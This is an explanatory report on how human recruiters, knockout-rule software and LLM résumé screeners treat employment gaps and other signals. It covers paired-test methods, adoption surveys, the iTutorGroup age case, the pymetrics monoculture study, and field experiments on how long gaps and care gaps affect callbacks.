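# How LLM résumé screeners treat employment gaps and criminal records compared with human recruiters

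## How résumé screening works and how it is tested for bias

In résumé screening, an employer decides whom to interview based only on written applications. Recruiters once did all of this work by reading the applications themselves. Software with fixed filters took over part of it, and some employers now use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read a document and answer questions about it. An LLM screener is an LLM that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects applicants based on these applications.

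Human recruiters have long treated applicants differently based on résumé details such as employment gaps (periods without paid work, for any reason), criminal records, signs of age and the prestige of a school. The evidence on human employers is good, because researchers have sent them thousands of fictitious applications and counted the replies. The evidence on LLM screeners is partial for employment gaps, age and schools, and very thin for criminal records. Ban-the-box laws forbid employers to ask about criminal records on the application form or early in hiring, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools.

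### One application, from submission to shortlist

Dana, a hypothetical applicant, spent two years caring for a parent and is now applying online for a job as an accounts clerk. Job postings attract more than 100 candidates on average, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025). The employer uses software called an applicant tracking system to collect, filter and sort every application.

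The system first parses the file, extracting the text and sorting it into fields such as employer, job title, start date, end date and degree. Parsing errors affect every later step. If the parser drops the end date of one job, an applicant's employment gap may appear longer than it was, or not appear at all. Errors are more likely with scanned or oddly formatted résumés. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built a small screening system around real applications to a Texas school district. They had to use character-recognition software to turn résumés in many formats into plain text, and they warned the LLM in its instructions that the text might be messy or incomplete.

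Next, knockout rules automatically reject applications that meet fixed conditions. Many use answers to questions in the application form. Fabris and colleagues describe questionnaires that filter out people who lack a requirement, such as a driving licence, or move up people with more years of experience. A rule can also use the dates in the résumé. If this employer rejects anyone with a gap longer than six months, Dana's application is rejected before a recruiter or an LLM reads it.

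If the rules don't reject Dana, software compares the résumé with the job description and produces a score or a yes or no. The system can then rank applicants by score and pass the top 20, say, to a recruiter. The recruiter may read all 20, open only the first five, or overrule the list, but has little reason to open the 63rd résumé. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work finding that people at the top of a ranking get a disproportionate share of recruiters' attention, whether or not they are hired. So even if a human makes every interview decision, the ranking can determine most rejections.

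Criminal background checks usually come after screening, and Fabris and colleagues place them in the selection stage. So an LLM screener is likely to receive information about a criminal record only if the application form asks for it or the résumé reveals it.

### What employers ask an LLM to do

When an LLM scores résumés, the employer or its software supplier writes a prompt, a text instruction sent to the model with the résumé. The simplest prompt asks for a decision. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 14 models on about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs. They told each model to act as an HR hiring manager, gave it the posting and one candidate's profile, and allowed it to answer only "yes" for a phone screen or "no".

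An LLM can also be prompted to score applicants. Gaebler and colleagues had the LLM write a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, then rate professionalism, experience and fit from 1 to 5, and finally rate from 1 to 5 whether the district should hire the person. Someone must then choose a cut-off to turn the scores into decisions. In the supplemental material for *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, a later version of the study, the researchers report that some models gave higher scores than others. They also report that hiring rates differed between groups by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the strictest cut-offs. A test with a lenient cut-off could therefore miss a penalty that applicants would face from an employer with a strict one.

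A prompt can also ask the model to pick the best of several résumés or rank them, so Dana's result depends on who else is in the batch. Suppose a two-year gap slightly lowers the model's assessment. If the model screens résumés one at a time, it may advance both Dana and an otherwise identical candidate with no gap, which hides the penalty. If it has to choose between them, it picks the other candidate. A forced-choice test can therefore show a large effect where a yes/no test of the same model shows almost none, and both results can be accurate.

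Employers also differ in how much guidance they give the model. The prompt in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) contains a persona for the model, a list of evaluation criteria, sample résumés with the judgment each should get, and a warning not to mark applicants down for blanks left by the removal of personal information. But many organisations use general-purpose LLMs without adapting them to the task, according to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

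It is hard to establish whether any of these screeners picks the right people. Castleman and colleagues point to the lack of a large collection of résumés that has a known correct ranking and that developers have not already used to train LLMs. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) works around this by generating baseline résumés for 14 jobs in India. These contained every required qualification and nothing more, on the assumption that a sound screener should at least shortlist them. Fifteen experts in the relevant fields checked which résumés suited which role, and their average agreement was 81%. The study then ran 210 résumés through four models, 20 times each, because the same model can give different answers to the same résumé, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the output.

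Many matching systems put no question to an LLM at all. They use embeddings, an older method. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system does this for the résumé (r) and the job description (j) and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (r · j) / (‖r‖ × ‖j‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. The screener ranks applicants by this number. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe a mixed version in which an LLM first rewrites the résumé and job in a standard structure and an embedding model then compares them. Dana's gap can still change the vector if the rewritten résumé keeps the dates. An employer can at least tell an LLM in its prompt to disregard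 the gap, which isn't possible with an embedding model.

### How many employers screen with AI

The highest figures for AI use in hiring come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Resume Genius (2026), which sells résumé-writing tools, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members and reported that 87% of hiring managers use AI somewhere in recruitment. Résumé screening was the most common use, at 58%.

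Surveys by organisations that do not sell screening products report far lower numbers. The most direct of these, AMOSA's *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (2026), done for the labour authorities of a group of Swiss cantons, surveyed 663 employers in November and December 2025. Thirteen per cent used AI in recruiting, mostly to write job advertisements, and 3.6% used it to screen or preselect applicants. Among firms with at least 250 employees, nearly a quarter used AI in recruiting. The sample is not representative and excludes employers with fewer than ten staff. In Germany, the digital industry association Bitkom (2025) found that 3% of companies used AI to analyse applicants' skills or potential.

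Two surveys by SHRM, the American professional association for human resources, suggest that about 12% of US organisations screened résumés with AI in December 2025. *The State of AI in HR 2026* reported that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, based on a survey of HR professionals that month (the report gives the number surveyed as both 1,908 and 1,722). In an earlier SHRM survey, from February 2025, 44% of the organisations that used AI in recruiting used it to screen résumés. The 12% estimate (0.27 × 0.44) assumes that this share still held in December.

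Even 12% is probably too high for American employers as a whole, since firms that employ HR professionals tend to be larger. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) drew on a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those asked. Only about 18% of firms used AI in any business function. Weighted by employment, the share rises to 32%, which means larger firms were more likely to use AI.

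In SHRM's December survey, 60% of organisations with 5,000 or more employees used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers also handle far more applications, so the share of applicants screened by AI is probably well above the share of employers that screen with it. None of these screening figures separates LLMs from older matching software.

### From the correspondence test to the paired test

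Social scientists test recruiters for discrimination because asking them about it reveals little. In a correspondence test, researchers write fictitious applications that match except for one detail, send them to real vacancies and compare the callback rates, the share of applications in each group that receive an interview request. Because the researchers decide which application carries the detail, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from that detail. Later tests follow Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment with distinctively Black and White names. In the largest recent test that Gao and colleagues describe, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies.

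The same design works on a model and costs little to run. The tester submits two applications that are identical except for one detail and records both decisions. This is called a paired test, whether the screener is a human or a model. For a model, the share of applications it advances replaces the callback rate. Gaebler and colleagues started from 801 real applicants and made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. To check that the models had picked up the change, they asked them in a separate run to name the applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. Tests of other signals need the same check, because a model that overlooks a date will not penalize it and will therefore appear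 fair.

Names are easy to test because they give an employer no information about ability. The four signals here are harder to test. Adding a two-year gap to a résumé either removes two years of work experience or moves the start of the career two years earlier, which makes the candidate look older. An early graduation year normally comes with more experience, and a famous school may have taught its students more. When a paired test finds an effect, it shows that the detail changed the decision, but not whether the change was unreasonable. Employers can offer reasons for considering gaps and schools.

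Researchers now often have an LLM write the test résumés, which can also distort the results. Yashwant and colleagues warn that the LLM may alter the apparent qualifications while adding the signal, and that a model may favour the style of text written by its own model family. They recommend writing the neutral résumé first, adding the signal in a separate step, and scoring with a model from a different developer. They also include unqualified candidates so that the test can detect signals that wrongly help a candidate as well as those that wrongly hurt one.

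### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives an LLM screener 1,000 pairs of résumés. The résumés in each pair are identical except that one names a prestigious university and the other a little-known one.

| | Little-known school: advanced | Little-known school: rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious school: advanced | 520 | 80 | 600 |
| Prestigious school: rejected | 30 | 370 | 400 |
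| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

The callback rates are 60% for the prestigious school and 55% for the little-known one. The callback gap (unrelated to employment gaps) is the difference, 5 percentage points. The callback ratio is the rate for the group suspected of being at a disadvantage divided by the rate for the other group. Here it is 55/60, or about 0.92, which means the résumé with the little-known school gets about 92 callbacks for every 100 that the prestigious version gets. Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 use the same arithmetic to calculate the impact ratio.

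The odds of advancing are the number advanced divided by the number rejected, so they are 600/400 = 1.50 for the prestigious school and 550/450 = 1.22 for the other. The odds ratio is the second divided by the first, or 0.81. Like the callback ratio, it equals 1 when the school makes no difference.

To judge whether a 5-point gap could be luck, testers use McNemar's test, which works on the pairs. In 890 of the 1,000 pairs both résumés met the same fate, and those pairs carry no information about which school did better. The other 110 are discordant: 80 times only the prestigious version advanced (b), and 30 times only the little-known one did (c). If the school had no effect, these pairs should split about evenly, 55 to 55. In the form that Gao and colleagues use, the statistic is

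χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 49² / 110 = 21.8

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, and a value of 21.8 or higher about three times in a million. Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the tester had compared 600 out of 1,000 with 550 out of 1,000 as if they were unrelated groups, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in forty.

If b is 300 and c is 250 but the table's totals stay the same, the callback rates, gap, ratio and odds ratio don't change, but χ² falls to 4.4, barely past the threshold. The school name now goes with a different decision in more than half the pairs, but most of those differences cancel out. Real models show a milder version of this. When Gao and colleagues varied only the name, GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different decisions in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs, or more than one in nine. These were split almost evenly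 between the two directions, so the average gap was close to zero. Some of the differences may come from names that help at one firm and hurt at another, and some may come from the model giving different answers to identical calls, which is why *Can AI Judge You?* ran every résumé 20 times. Running each résumé once cannot separate the two causes. Yashwant and colleagues had a similar problem in their trial of 100 base candidates, where one borderline warning came from the neutral résumés, which had no added signal.

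A small p-value also does not measure the size of a gap. With 24,024 pairs per model, Gao and colleagues found statistically significant callback gaps of well under one percentage point.

### Why human and model gaps do not compare directly

Employers call back few applicants. Gao and colleagues quote a base callback rate of about 6.5% and a gap of about 3.2 points for the 2004 name experiment, while the models they tested advanced between 13% and 91% of candidates. The same gap in points is a larger relative disadvantage when fewer candidates advance. If employers call back 10% of one group and 5% of another, the gap is 5 points, as in the worked example, but the callback ratio is 0.50 instead of 0.92, and the disadvantaged group has to send twice as many applications to get the same number of interviews.

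Comparing gaps in percentage points can be misleading when overall callback rates differ. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points between White and Black names exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters measured among employers. But the model advanced 91% of all applicants, so its callback ratio was about 0.98, compared with roughly 0.67 in the 2004 experiment. When most applicants advance, however, the callback ratio can obscure differences in who is rejected. Here, the same gap means about a quarter more rejections for the disadvantaged group. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting rejections instead of acceptances only inverts it.

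Limits on interview slots explain part of the difference between the rates at which employers and models advance applicants. An employer with five slots must reject most applicants, while a model that gets one résumé at a time and no limit can advance nearly all of them. Gao and colleagues gave their models only the firm, job title, location and date of each posting, which left the models few reasons to reject anyone.

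A field experiment also averages over many employers who disagree with one another, so an applicant rejected by one may do well with the next. Running twenty-four thousand pairs through one model tests only a single screener. The narrow margin of error reflects how consistent that model is across postings under one prompt, and it gives little information about other models or prompts. If many employers adopt the same model, an applicant may face the same penalty at every one of them, which a field experiment's average would not reveal.

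Finally, a field experiment records only the employer's reply. An employer may not reply because a recruiter read the résumé and disliked it, because a knockout rule removed it, or because the job was already filled. Some employers use screening software, so some of the "human" callbacks in recent experiments partly reflect the software's decisions. A test of an LLM covers only the screening step and leaves out the recruiter, who might have corrected the LLM's decision or made it worse.

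For these reasons, the following sections compare human employers and LLM screeners by the direction of the effect and the callback ratio, and give the two callback rates where a study reports them. Where a model advances more than half of all applicants, the odds ratio serves as a check. Some LLM studies report only average scores, which can show whether a signal helps or hurts applicants but not how many interviews they lose because of it.

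## Fixed filters and ranking software used before LLMs

Employers used software to reject applicants long before LLMs could read résumés, and current hiring systems still offer the older methods alongside the new ones. Some products apply knockout rules that a recruiter enters. Others score applicants with a model that a supplier has trained, often on data about the employer's own staff.

### How recruiters set knockout rules

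Recruiters can set knockout rules without programming. In the applicant tracking system Workable, a recruiter adds a yes/no question to the application form and chooses to disqualify anyone who answers "No". A form can have several of these questions, and one "No" disqualifies the applicant. The applicant still gets a confirmation email, and the system files the application under a tab for disqualified candidates. SAP's SuccessFactors works similarly, and employers can switch on an email that notifies the applicant. Freshteam's suggested rules cover years of experience, notice period, visa status and minimum age.

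In Kula, another hiring system, any recruiter working on a job can create such rules, and the software then rejects matching applicants without manual review (*Auto-rejection rules and knockout questions*, 2026). The rules cover only people who apply through the careers page, not candidates whom a recruiter found or added by hand (Kula, *Knockout questions*). A contact inside the company could therefore get Dana past a rule that would reject the same application on the website. Employers like these rules because they save time. Auburn University (2020) told its staff that screening questions would get applications to departments much more quickly.

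For Dana, the question might be "Have you done any paid work in the past six months?" Dana would have to answer no, with no room to mention two years of caring for a parent. A question such as "Can you pass a criminal background check?" moves a check that usually comes after screening to the start of the process. Someone with a minor conviction from fifteen years ago may answer no, even if the employer would have overlooked the conviction later. An upper limit on years of experience rejects people with long careers without mentioning age. Each rule depends on one answer, so nothing else in the application can make up for a disqualifying one.

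### How many employers filter on gaps

The best-known figures on these filters come from *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. In January and February 2020, the researchers surveyed 2,275 executives at companies with at least 50 employees in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. They later surveyed 8,720 current and former "hidden workers", people who are out of work or short of hours and tend to be overlooked in hiring.

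Fuller and colleagues found that 63% of the employers they surveyed had recruitment software, and 94% of those used it to filter or rank middle-skill candidates. They asked only these employers about filtering by employment gap, and 48% filtered out candidates with a gap of more than six months. So about 28% of all the employers surveyed had a gap filter for middle-skill jobs (0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48).

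That share is well below the one Fuller gave the Harvard Gazette (2021), which was that half of all US companies have such a filter. Recruitment software was more common among the American respondents, at 75%, but even among them only about a third would have a gap filter, assuming American users set one as often as other users. Small firms, which the survey left out, probably use them less.

The survey's figure on recruitment software has spread in a similar way. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, says that 90% of US employers use AI screening tools. The research paper behind the article attributes a similar figure to *Hidden Workers*, but there the figure covers only employers that already had recruitment software.

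The executives also answered questions about eleven other criteria, including criminal records, years of experience, academic performance, vocational credentials, work authorisation and "working style". For every criterion, 32% to 51% of respondents reported filtering on it, and the shares that ranked on it fell in the same range. Working style and the legal right to work got oddly similar answers. The respondents, who included chief executives and heads of human resources, may not know how their recruiters have configured the software, and the survey did not check the settings. The 48% is therefore a rough estimate.

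According to Fuller and colleagues, employers filter on gaps because they believe people with recent experience have better skills. This is statistical discrimination, or judging a person by the believed average of their group when information about the person is missing. A date filter can't account for why someone left work, such as a difficult pregnancy, a partner's illness or a spouse's new military posting.

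For middle-skill jobs, 94% of employers surveyed said their hiring process screened out people who could do the job but didn't match the exact criteria. For high-skill jobs, 88% said so. Both figures include employers who answered "sometimes". Fuller and colleagues recommend replacing conditions that exclude people with conditions that look for relevant skills. A rule requiring five years of technical sales experience in total would accept someone who has taken two years off, while a rule requiring a similar job within the past few months would not. Both are fixed rules and equally easy to set.

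### An age limit in the software: iTutorGroup

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) announced in September 2023 that iTutorGroup would pay $365,000 to settle an age discrimination lawsuit. The group consisted of three linked companies that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

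The alleged rule came to light through an accidental paired test. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse recounts in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc.*, a woman over 55 applied with her real birth date and the software automatically rejected her. She applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. According to the trade publication HR Dive, she sent the second application about a day after the first and changed nothing else. One such pair is strong evidence that a fixed rule rejects applicants by age, because the rule gives the same answer every time. It would be much weaker evidence about a trained model, in which a birth date might change the decision for one applicant but not another.

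The companies denied the allegations and argued that their tutors were contractors, whom the age discrimination law does not cover. They settled before the case reached the evidence about the software, so no court ruled on whether the rule existed. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), they admitted no wrongdoing, but they may not screen tutors by age or ask for a date of birth before making a job offer, though they may ask whether an applicant is over 18. Without dates of birth, they would lack the information the alleged rule needed, but they could still estimate an applicant's age from graduation years and job dates.

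Comparing a birth date with an age limit takes no AI, although the Clearinghouse describes the software as AI-aided. Discrimination is harder to prove when nobody has written an age limit into the software, as in Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit over a large supplier's screening tools.

### A trained model used by 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public records of a trained screening tool. It covers the results of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all screened by one supplier, pymetrics. Pymetrics shared the data voluntarily, and its agreement with the researchers let it request the removal of confidential information but not block publication.

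The pymetrics tool assessed applicants using 12 or 16 online games, not their résumés. The games were designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job from those of random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants with scores above 0.5 received a "recommend", and the rest, about 42%, were unlikely to get further.

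The study therefore has no direct evidence on how software treats gaps, criminal records or schools. It reports outcomes by race and gender but not by age, and the tool was not an LLM. Two of its findings could still apply to résumé screeners. Disparities can disappear when an auditor pools many jobs, and a supplier shared by several employers can affect the same applicant at one employer after another.

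Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. US regulators look more closely when the ratio is below 0.8 (the four-fifths rule) and the difference is statistically significant. The pooled figures raise no concern by that standard, as pymetrics had found in an earlier analysis, but US guidelines apply the test to each job separately.

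Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose a tool screens equal numbers of Black and White applicants, with each group split evenly between two jobs. It recommends 80% of the Black applicants and 50% of the White applicants for warehouse work, and 40% and 70% for finance. The pooled rate is 60% for both groups, so the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 1, but in finance that ratio is 0.57.

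Bommasani and colleagues also tested positions separately. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 10.6% fell below the threshold by more than chance would explain, and these received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, the shares were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. These figures cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who stated their race. A low ratio can prompt an investigation, but it does not alone make an employer's conduct illegal. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

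The disparities arose even though the games contained no names, schools or dates and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. So an employer that deletes such details from résumés before an LLM screens them cannot assume that groups will advance at equal rates.

### Repeated rejection by a shared vendor

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that when screening systems share components, more people will be rejected by every employer they apply to. Its main example was résumé screening. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, tests this idea.

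To test this, Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of people rejected everywhere with the share they would expect if each position decided independently. If position *j* recommends a share *s*<sub>j</sub> of its applicants, the chance of rejection from all *k* positions is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

If every position independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the chance of being rejected from four positions out of four would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The observed figure was 10%. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate instead of the average, and found that the observed share was higher than expected for every number of applications.

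The study's most quoted result is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions received no recommendation. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so this result describes about 21 people. About 84% of applicants applied just once, so they could not be rejected repeatedly.

Applicants were rejected repeatedly partly because pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company, so an applicant would get the same score at each. But few people applied to two companies that used the same model. Most of the repeated rejection came from different models that gave similar weight to the same game results.

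Bommasani and colleagues argue that ordinary hiring does not show this pattern. They reanalysed Kline, Rose and Walters's field experiment on large US firms and found that rejections were close to what would be expected if each were independent of the others. Among fictitious applicants with four applications, 28.9% were rejected every time, compared with an expected 33.3%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline, Rose and Walters designed their fictitious résumés to be equally appealing, while real applicants vary in quality. A person who suits one analyst job badly will often suit the next one badly too, so recruiters acting independently could reject that person for the same good reason. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection. Their evidence shows that the same people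 were rejected repeatedly more often than chance predicts, but not how much of that is due to the shared supplier.

They also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its other models, which gave usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models. But most people apply to a limited range of jobs. When the researchers restricted each person to models that had also screened people with overlapping applications, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

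*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) offers a counterargument. If every firm uses the same ranking and hires the best candidate still available, the runner-up at one firm can get the job at the next. If the firms use different rankings, a person could come second in all of them and get no job. This argument does not apply to a fixed cut-off such as pymetrics' 0.5, because an applicant who scores below it is still rejected after everyone with a higher score has found a job elsewhere.

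Knockout rules can have the same effect without a shared supplier. Every employer that sets a six-month limit on gaps rejects Dana, whichever company made its software. LLMs could recreate the problem of a shared supplier, because competing suppliers may build their products on the same model.

### Blunt rules and hidden weights

Knockout rules make crude mistakes, but employers can find them easily. If the limit is six months, a seven-month employment gap disqualifies an applicant however strong the rest of the application, while a five-month gap does not. The employer can see the rule in the settings, and Kula's system records which rule rejected each candidate. An employer that dislikes the results can change the limit. Applicants usually know much less, and may have only a confirmation email.

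A trained ranker can weigh a gap against everything else, so a strong skills match may make up for it, but its mistakes are harder to trace. If a supplier trains a résumé model on an employer's current staff and few of them have gaps, the model may learn to give lower scores to people who do, without anyone deciding to penalize gaps. An employer looking for the cause would find the list of staff it had supplied as examples and thousands of numerical weights. Even with millions of results, Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models picked good employees, or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well.

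Fixed rules and the pymetrics models give the same result each time for the same input, which allowed the researchers to rerun applicants through hundreds of models. LLMs lack this consistency, so a recruiter who writes a rule about employment gaps into the prompt can't count on the model to apply it every time.

Unlike experiments, records from working systems cover real people applying for jobs they chose, can follow one person from employer to employer, and show how many applications a disparity affects. But the applicants pymetrics screened differed in ways its data did not capture, so isolating the effect of a single detail still requires a paired test.

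Records also cover only the software's part of screening. Bommasani and colleagues treated "do not recommend" as a rejection, but they could not see what recruiters did next. Outsiders get such records only if a supplier agrees to share them. The researchers know of no practical way to obtain data from other suppliers, and they worry their findings will make companies less willing to share it.

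## Employment gaps: how human employers respond

Correspondence tests can isolate the effect of an employment gap, but the size of the effect on human employers varies between tests. In one American experiment, callbacks fell by almost half over the first eight months out of work. In another, gaps of up to a year made no difference. Employers also care why an applicant stopped working, but findings differ on which reasons employers mind most.

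### Gaps with no explanation

Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent 12,054 fictitious résumés to 3,040 online job postings in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. The jobs were in sales, customer service and clerical work, and nearly every employer received four résumés. About a quarter of the applicants had a job. The researchers randomly assigned the rest between 1 and 36 months out of work. They counted a reply as a callback only if the employer asked for an interview.

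About 7% of applicants who had been out of work for one month got a callback, compared with about 4% of those out of work for eight months. The rate barely changed between nine months and three years. The 45% drop between one and eight months is larger than the 33% drop for Black-sounding names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment.

None of these résumés explained the gap. The researchers had collected about 1,200 real résumés. Among those from unemployed people, roughly 95% gave no reason for being out of work, but about three quarters gave the month and year the person last worked. The researchers also checked that readers notice a gap, as Gaebler and colleagues checked that models detect a name. MBA students who reviewed résumés remembered the length of unemployment about as well as education or experience.

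Employed applicants had a callback rate about two percentage points lower than people who had just lost a job. Kroft and colleagues suggest that employers may see employed applicants as job hoppers, expect them to bargain harder or need someone who can start at once. The size of the penalty for a long gap therefore depends on the comparison group. Applicants out of work for eight months or more were called back at about 0.55 times the rate of those one month out of work, and roughly 0.8 times the rate of those with a job.

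In a 2007 Swedish experiment, Eriksson and Rooth tested current and past employment gaps separately by sending 8,466 applications to 3,786 employers (*Do Employers Use Unemployment as a Sorting Criterion When Hiring?*, 2014). The applicants were 32 or younger, with gaps of up to a year. *Do Employers Care About Potential Employees' Long-term Unemployment Spells?* (2014), a Chicago Policy Review summary of the study, reports that current gaps of six months or less had no effect on callbacks. At nine months, callbacks fell by about 20% for low- and medium-skill jobs but did not fall for high-skill jobs. Past gaps made no difference at any skill level, and one year of work offset the effect of a year's unemployment. This suggests that Dana, who is still out of work, would get more callbacks if the same gap were a few years in the past.

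Other American experiments found no penalty. For *Determinants of Callbacks to Job Applications* (2016), Farber, Silverman and von Wachter applied for administrative jobs in eight cities between 2012 and 2014, using fictitious college-educated women aged 35 to 58. The length of unemployment had no effect on callbacks. Slides by the same researchers, *Audit Study of Application Callbacks* (2016), report that Nunley and colleagues also found no effect when they tested gaps of 3 to 12 months on graduates aged 25 and 26. But Rand Ghayad, then a graduate student at Northeastern University, found a strong penalty in another US experiment. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Out of Work Over 9 Months?* (2013), employers avoided applicants with long gaps even when those applicants had better experience than the others.

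### Why the experiments conflict

Age seemed a likely explanation, because the applicants in Kroft and colleagues' study were 27 on average and those in the study by Farber, Silverman and von Wachter were at least 35. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2018), in *Whom Do Employers Want?*, give a theoretical reason for expecting a difference. An employer judges ability from several imperfect signals, such as earlier jobs, education and the current gap, and gives each one a weight that depends on its precision, *h*. The effect of the gap on the employer's estimate is

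effect = α × h<sub>gap</sub> / (h₁ + h₂ + … + h<sub>k</sub>)

where the sum runs over all *k* signals, including the gap, and α sets the direction and scale. For a gap, α is negative. Suppose the gap has a precision of 1 and the other signals from a short career add up to 4. The gap then gets a fifth of the total weight. If a longer career brings the other signals to 9, the gap gets a tenth. Older applicants should therefore lose less from the same gap.

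To test this, the researchers sent 8,488 résumés to 2,122 job advertisements in the same eight cities in 2017. The applicants were between 22 and 61 and had been out of work for 0, 4, 12, 24 or 52 weeks. The callback rate stayed between 11.0% and 12.3% for gaps of up to 24 weeks, then fell to 9.1% at 52 weeks. The pattern was similar at every age, so age does not explain why the earlier studies disagreed. These callbacks include requests for more information. Interview requests alone, the measure Kroft and colleagues used, were only slightly less common at 52 weeks (7.0%) than for applicants who had just left work (7.6%).

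Differences in gap length explain some of the conflict between these results. In Sweden the penalty appeared between six and nine months, and in the 2017 experiment between 24 and 52 weeks. Both patterns would fit knockout rules that reject applicants with gaps of more than six months, though none of these researchers could see the employers' software settings. Such rules can't explain the American result from 2011–12, where callbacks were already falling in the first months.

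The type of job may also matter. Eriksson and Rooth found no penalty in high-skill jobs. Kroft and colleagues found similar penalties for applicants with and without a bachelor's degree, but the penalty was concentrated in the construction, manufacturing and trade industries, and they found no significant effect in business, financial or professional services. They also found a penalty in clerical jobs, for which all their applicants were women, whereas Farber, Silverman and von Wachter found none in a similar setting.

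Labour market conditions are a weaker explanation for the disagreement, though they clearly affected the results within one study. Kroft and colleagues found that callbacks fell faster with time out of work in cities with low unemployment, and that a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in the local unemployment rate removed nearly all of the effect. Unemployment averaged about 4% in the cities of the 2017 experiment, compared with 9.4% in the earlier study, so the 2017 experiment should have found a steep decline. It found none over the first 24 weeks.

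Farber and colleagues concluded that they could not reconcile the findings. The experiments have mixed results for gaps of less than six months. For gaps of nine months to a year, most of them show a penalty in ordinary jobs, but the 2012–14 experiment and the one by Nunley and colleagues do not.

### What happens to real job seekers

Unlike fictitious applicants, real ones get discouraged and change the jobs they apply for. *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell* (Cederlöf and Roman, 2025) uses 2.4 million monthly reports that Swedish job seekers had to submit to keep their unemployment benefits. The reports list applications and interviews with their dates.

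Over the first year, the chance of getting an interview fell by about 6% a month. Most of this decline is selection. People who get interviews easily soon find work and leave the data, so those who remain were less likely to get interviews from the start. For the same person over time, the chance fell by only 0.76% to 0.87% a month. On this estimate, being out of work itself causes 10% to 14% of the decline, and a full year out of work reduces an applicant's interviews by about a tenth. That is half the penalty that Eriksson and Rooth found at nine months, and far less than the American drop of 45%. The decline for the same person was about 50% steeper where jobs were plentiful, which is consistent with what Kroft and colleagues found.

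These findings complicate the case against employers who penalize gaps. People who have long been out of work differ, on average, from those who have just lost a job, so an employer who expects less of them may be right about the group. But some of those differences may be visible elsewhere in the application, and the average is a poor guide to someone like Dana, who was not looking for work during the gap.

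### Gaps for care

In the experiments above, employers had to guess the reason for the gap, and might even suspect a prison sentence. *Stay at home parents face a big job market penalty* (Weisshaar, 2018) describes an experiment that varied the reason. It used 3,374 job listings in five professional occupations across 50 US cities in 2015 and 2016. Every applicant was a parent. Some had a job, some had been laid off, and some had quit to look after their children. The last two groups had been out of work for a year and a half.

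Employed mothers got callbacks for 15.3% of applications, laid-off mothers for 9.7% and stay-at-home mothers for 4.9%. The rates for fathers were 14.6%, 8.8% and 5.4%. The laid-off and stay-at-home applicants had the same skills, experience and time away, so the difference between them must come from the reason they gave for the gap. It can't be a penalty for parenthood itself, because all the applicants had children.

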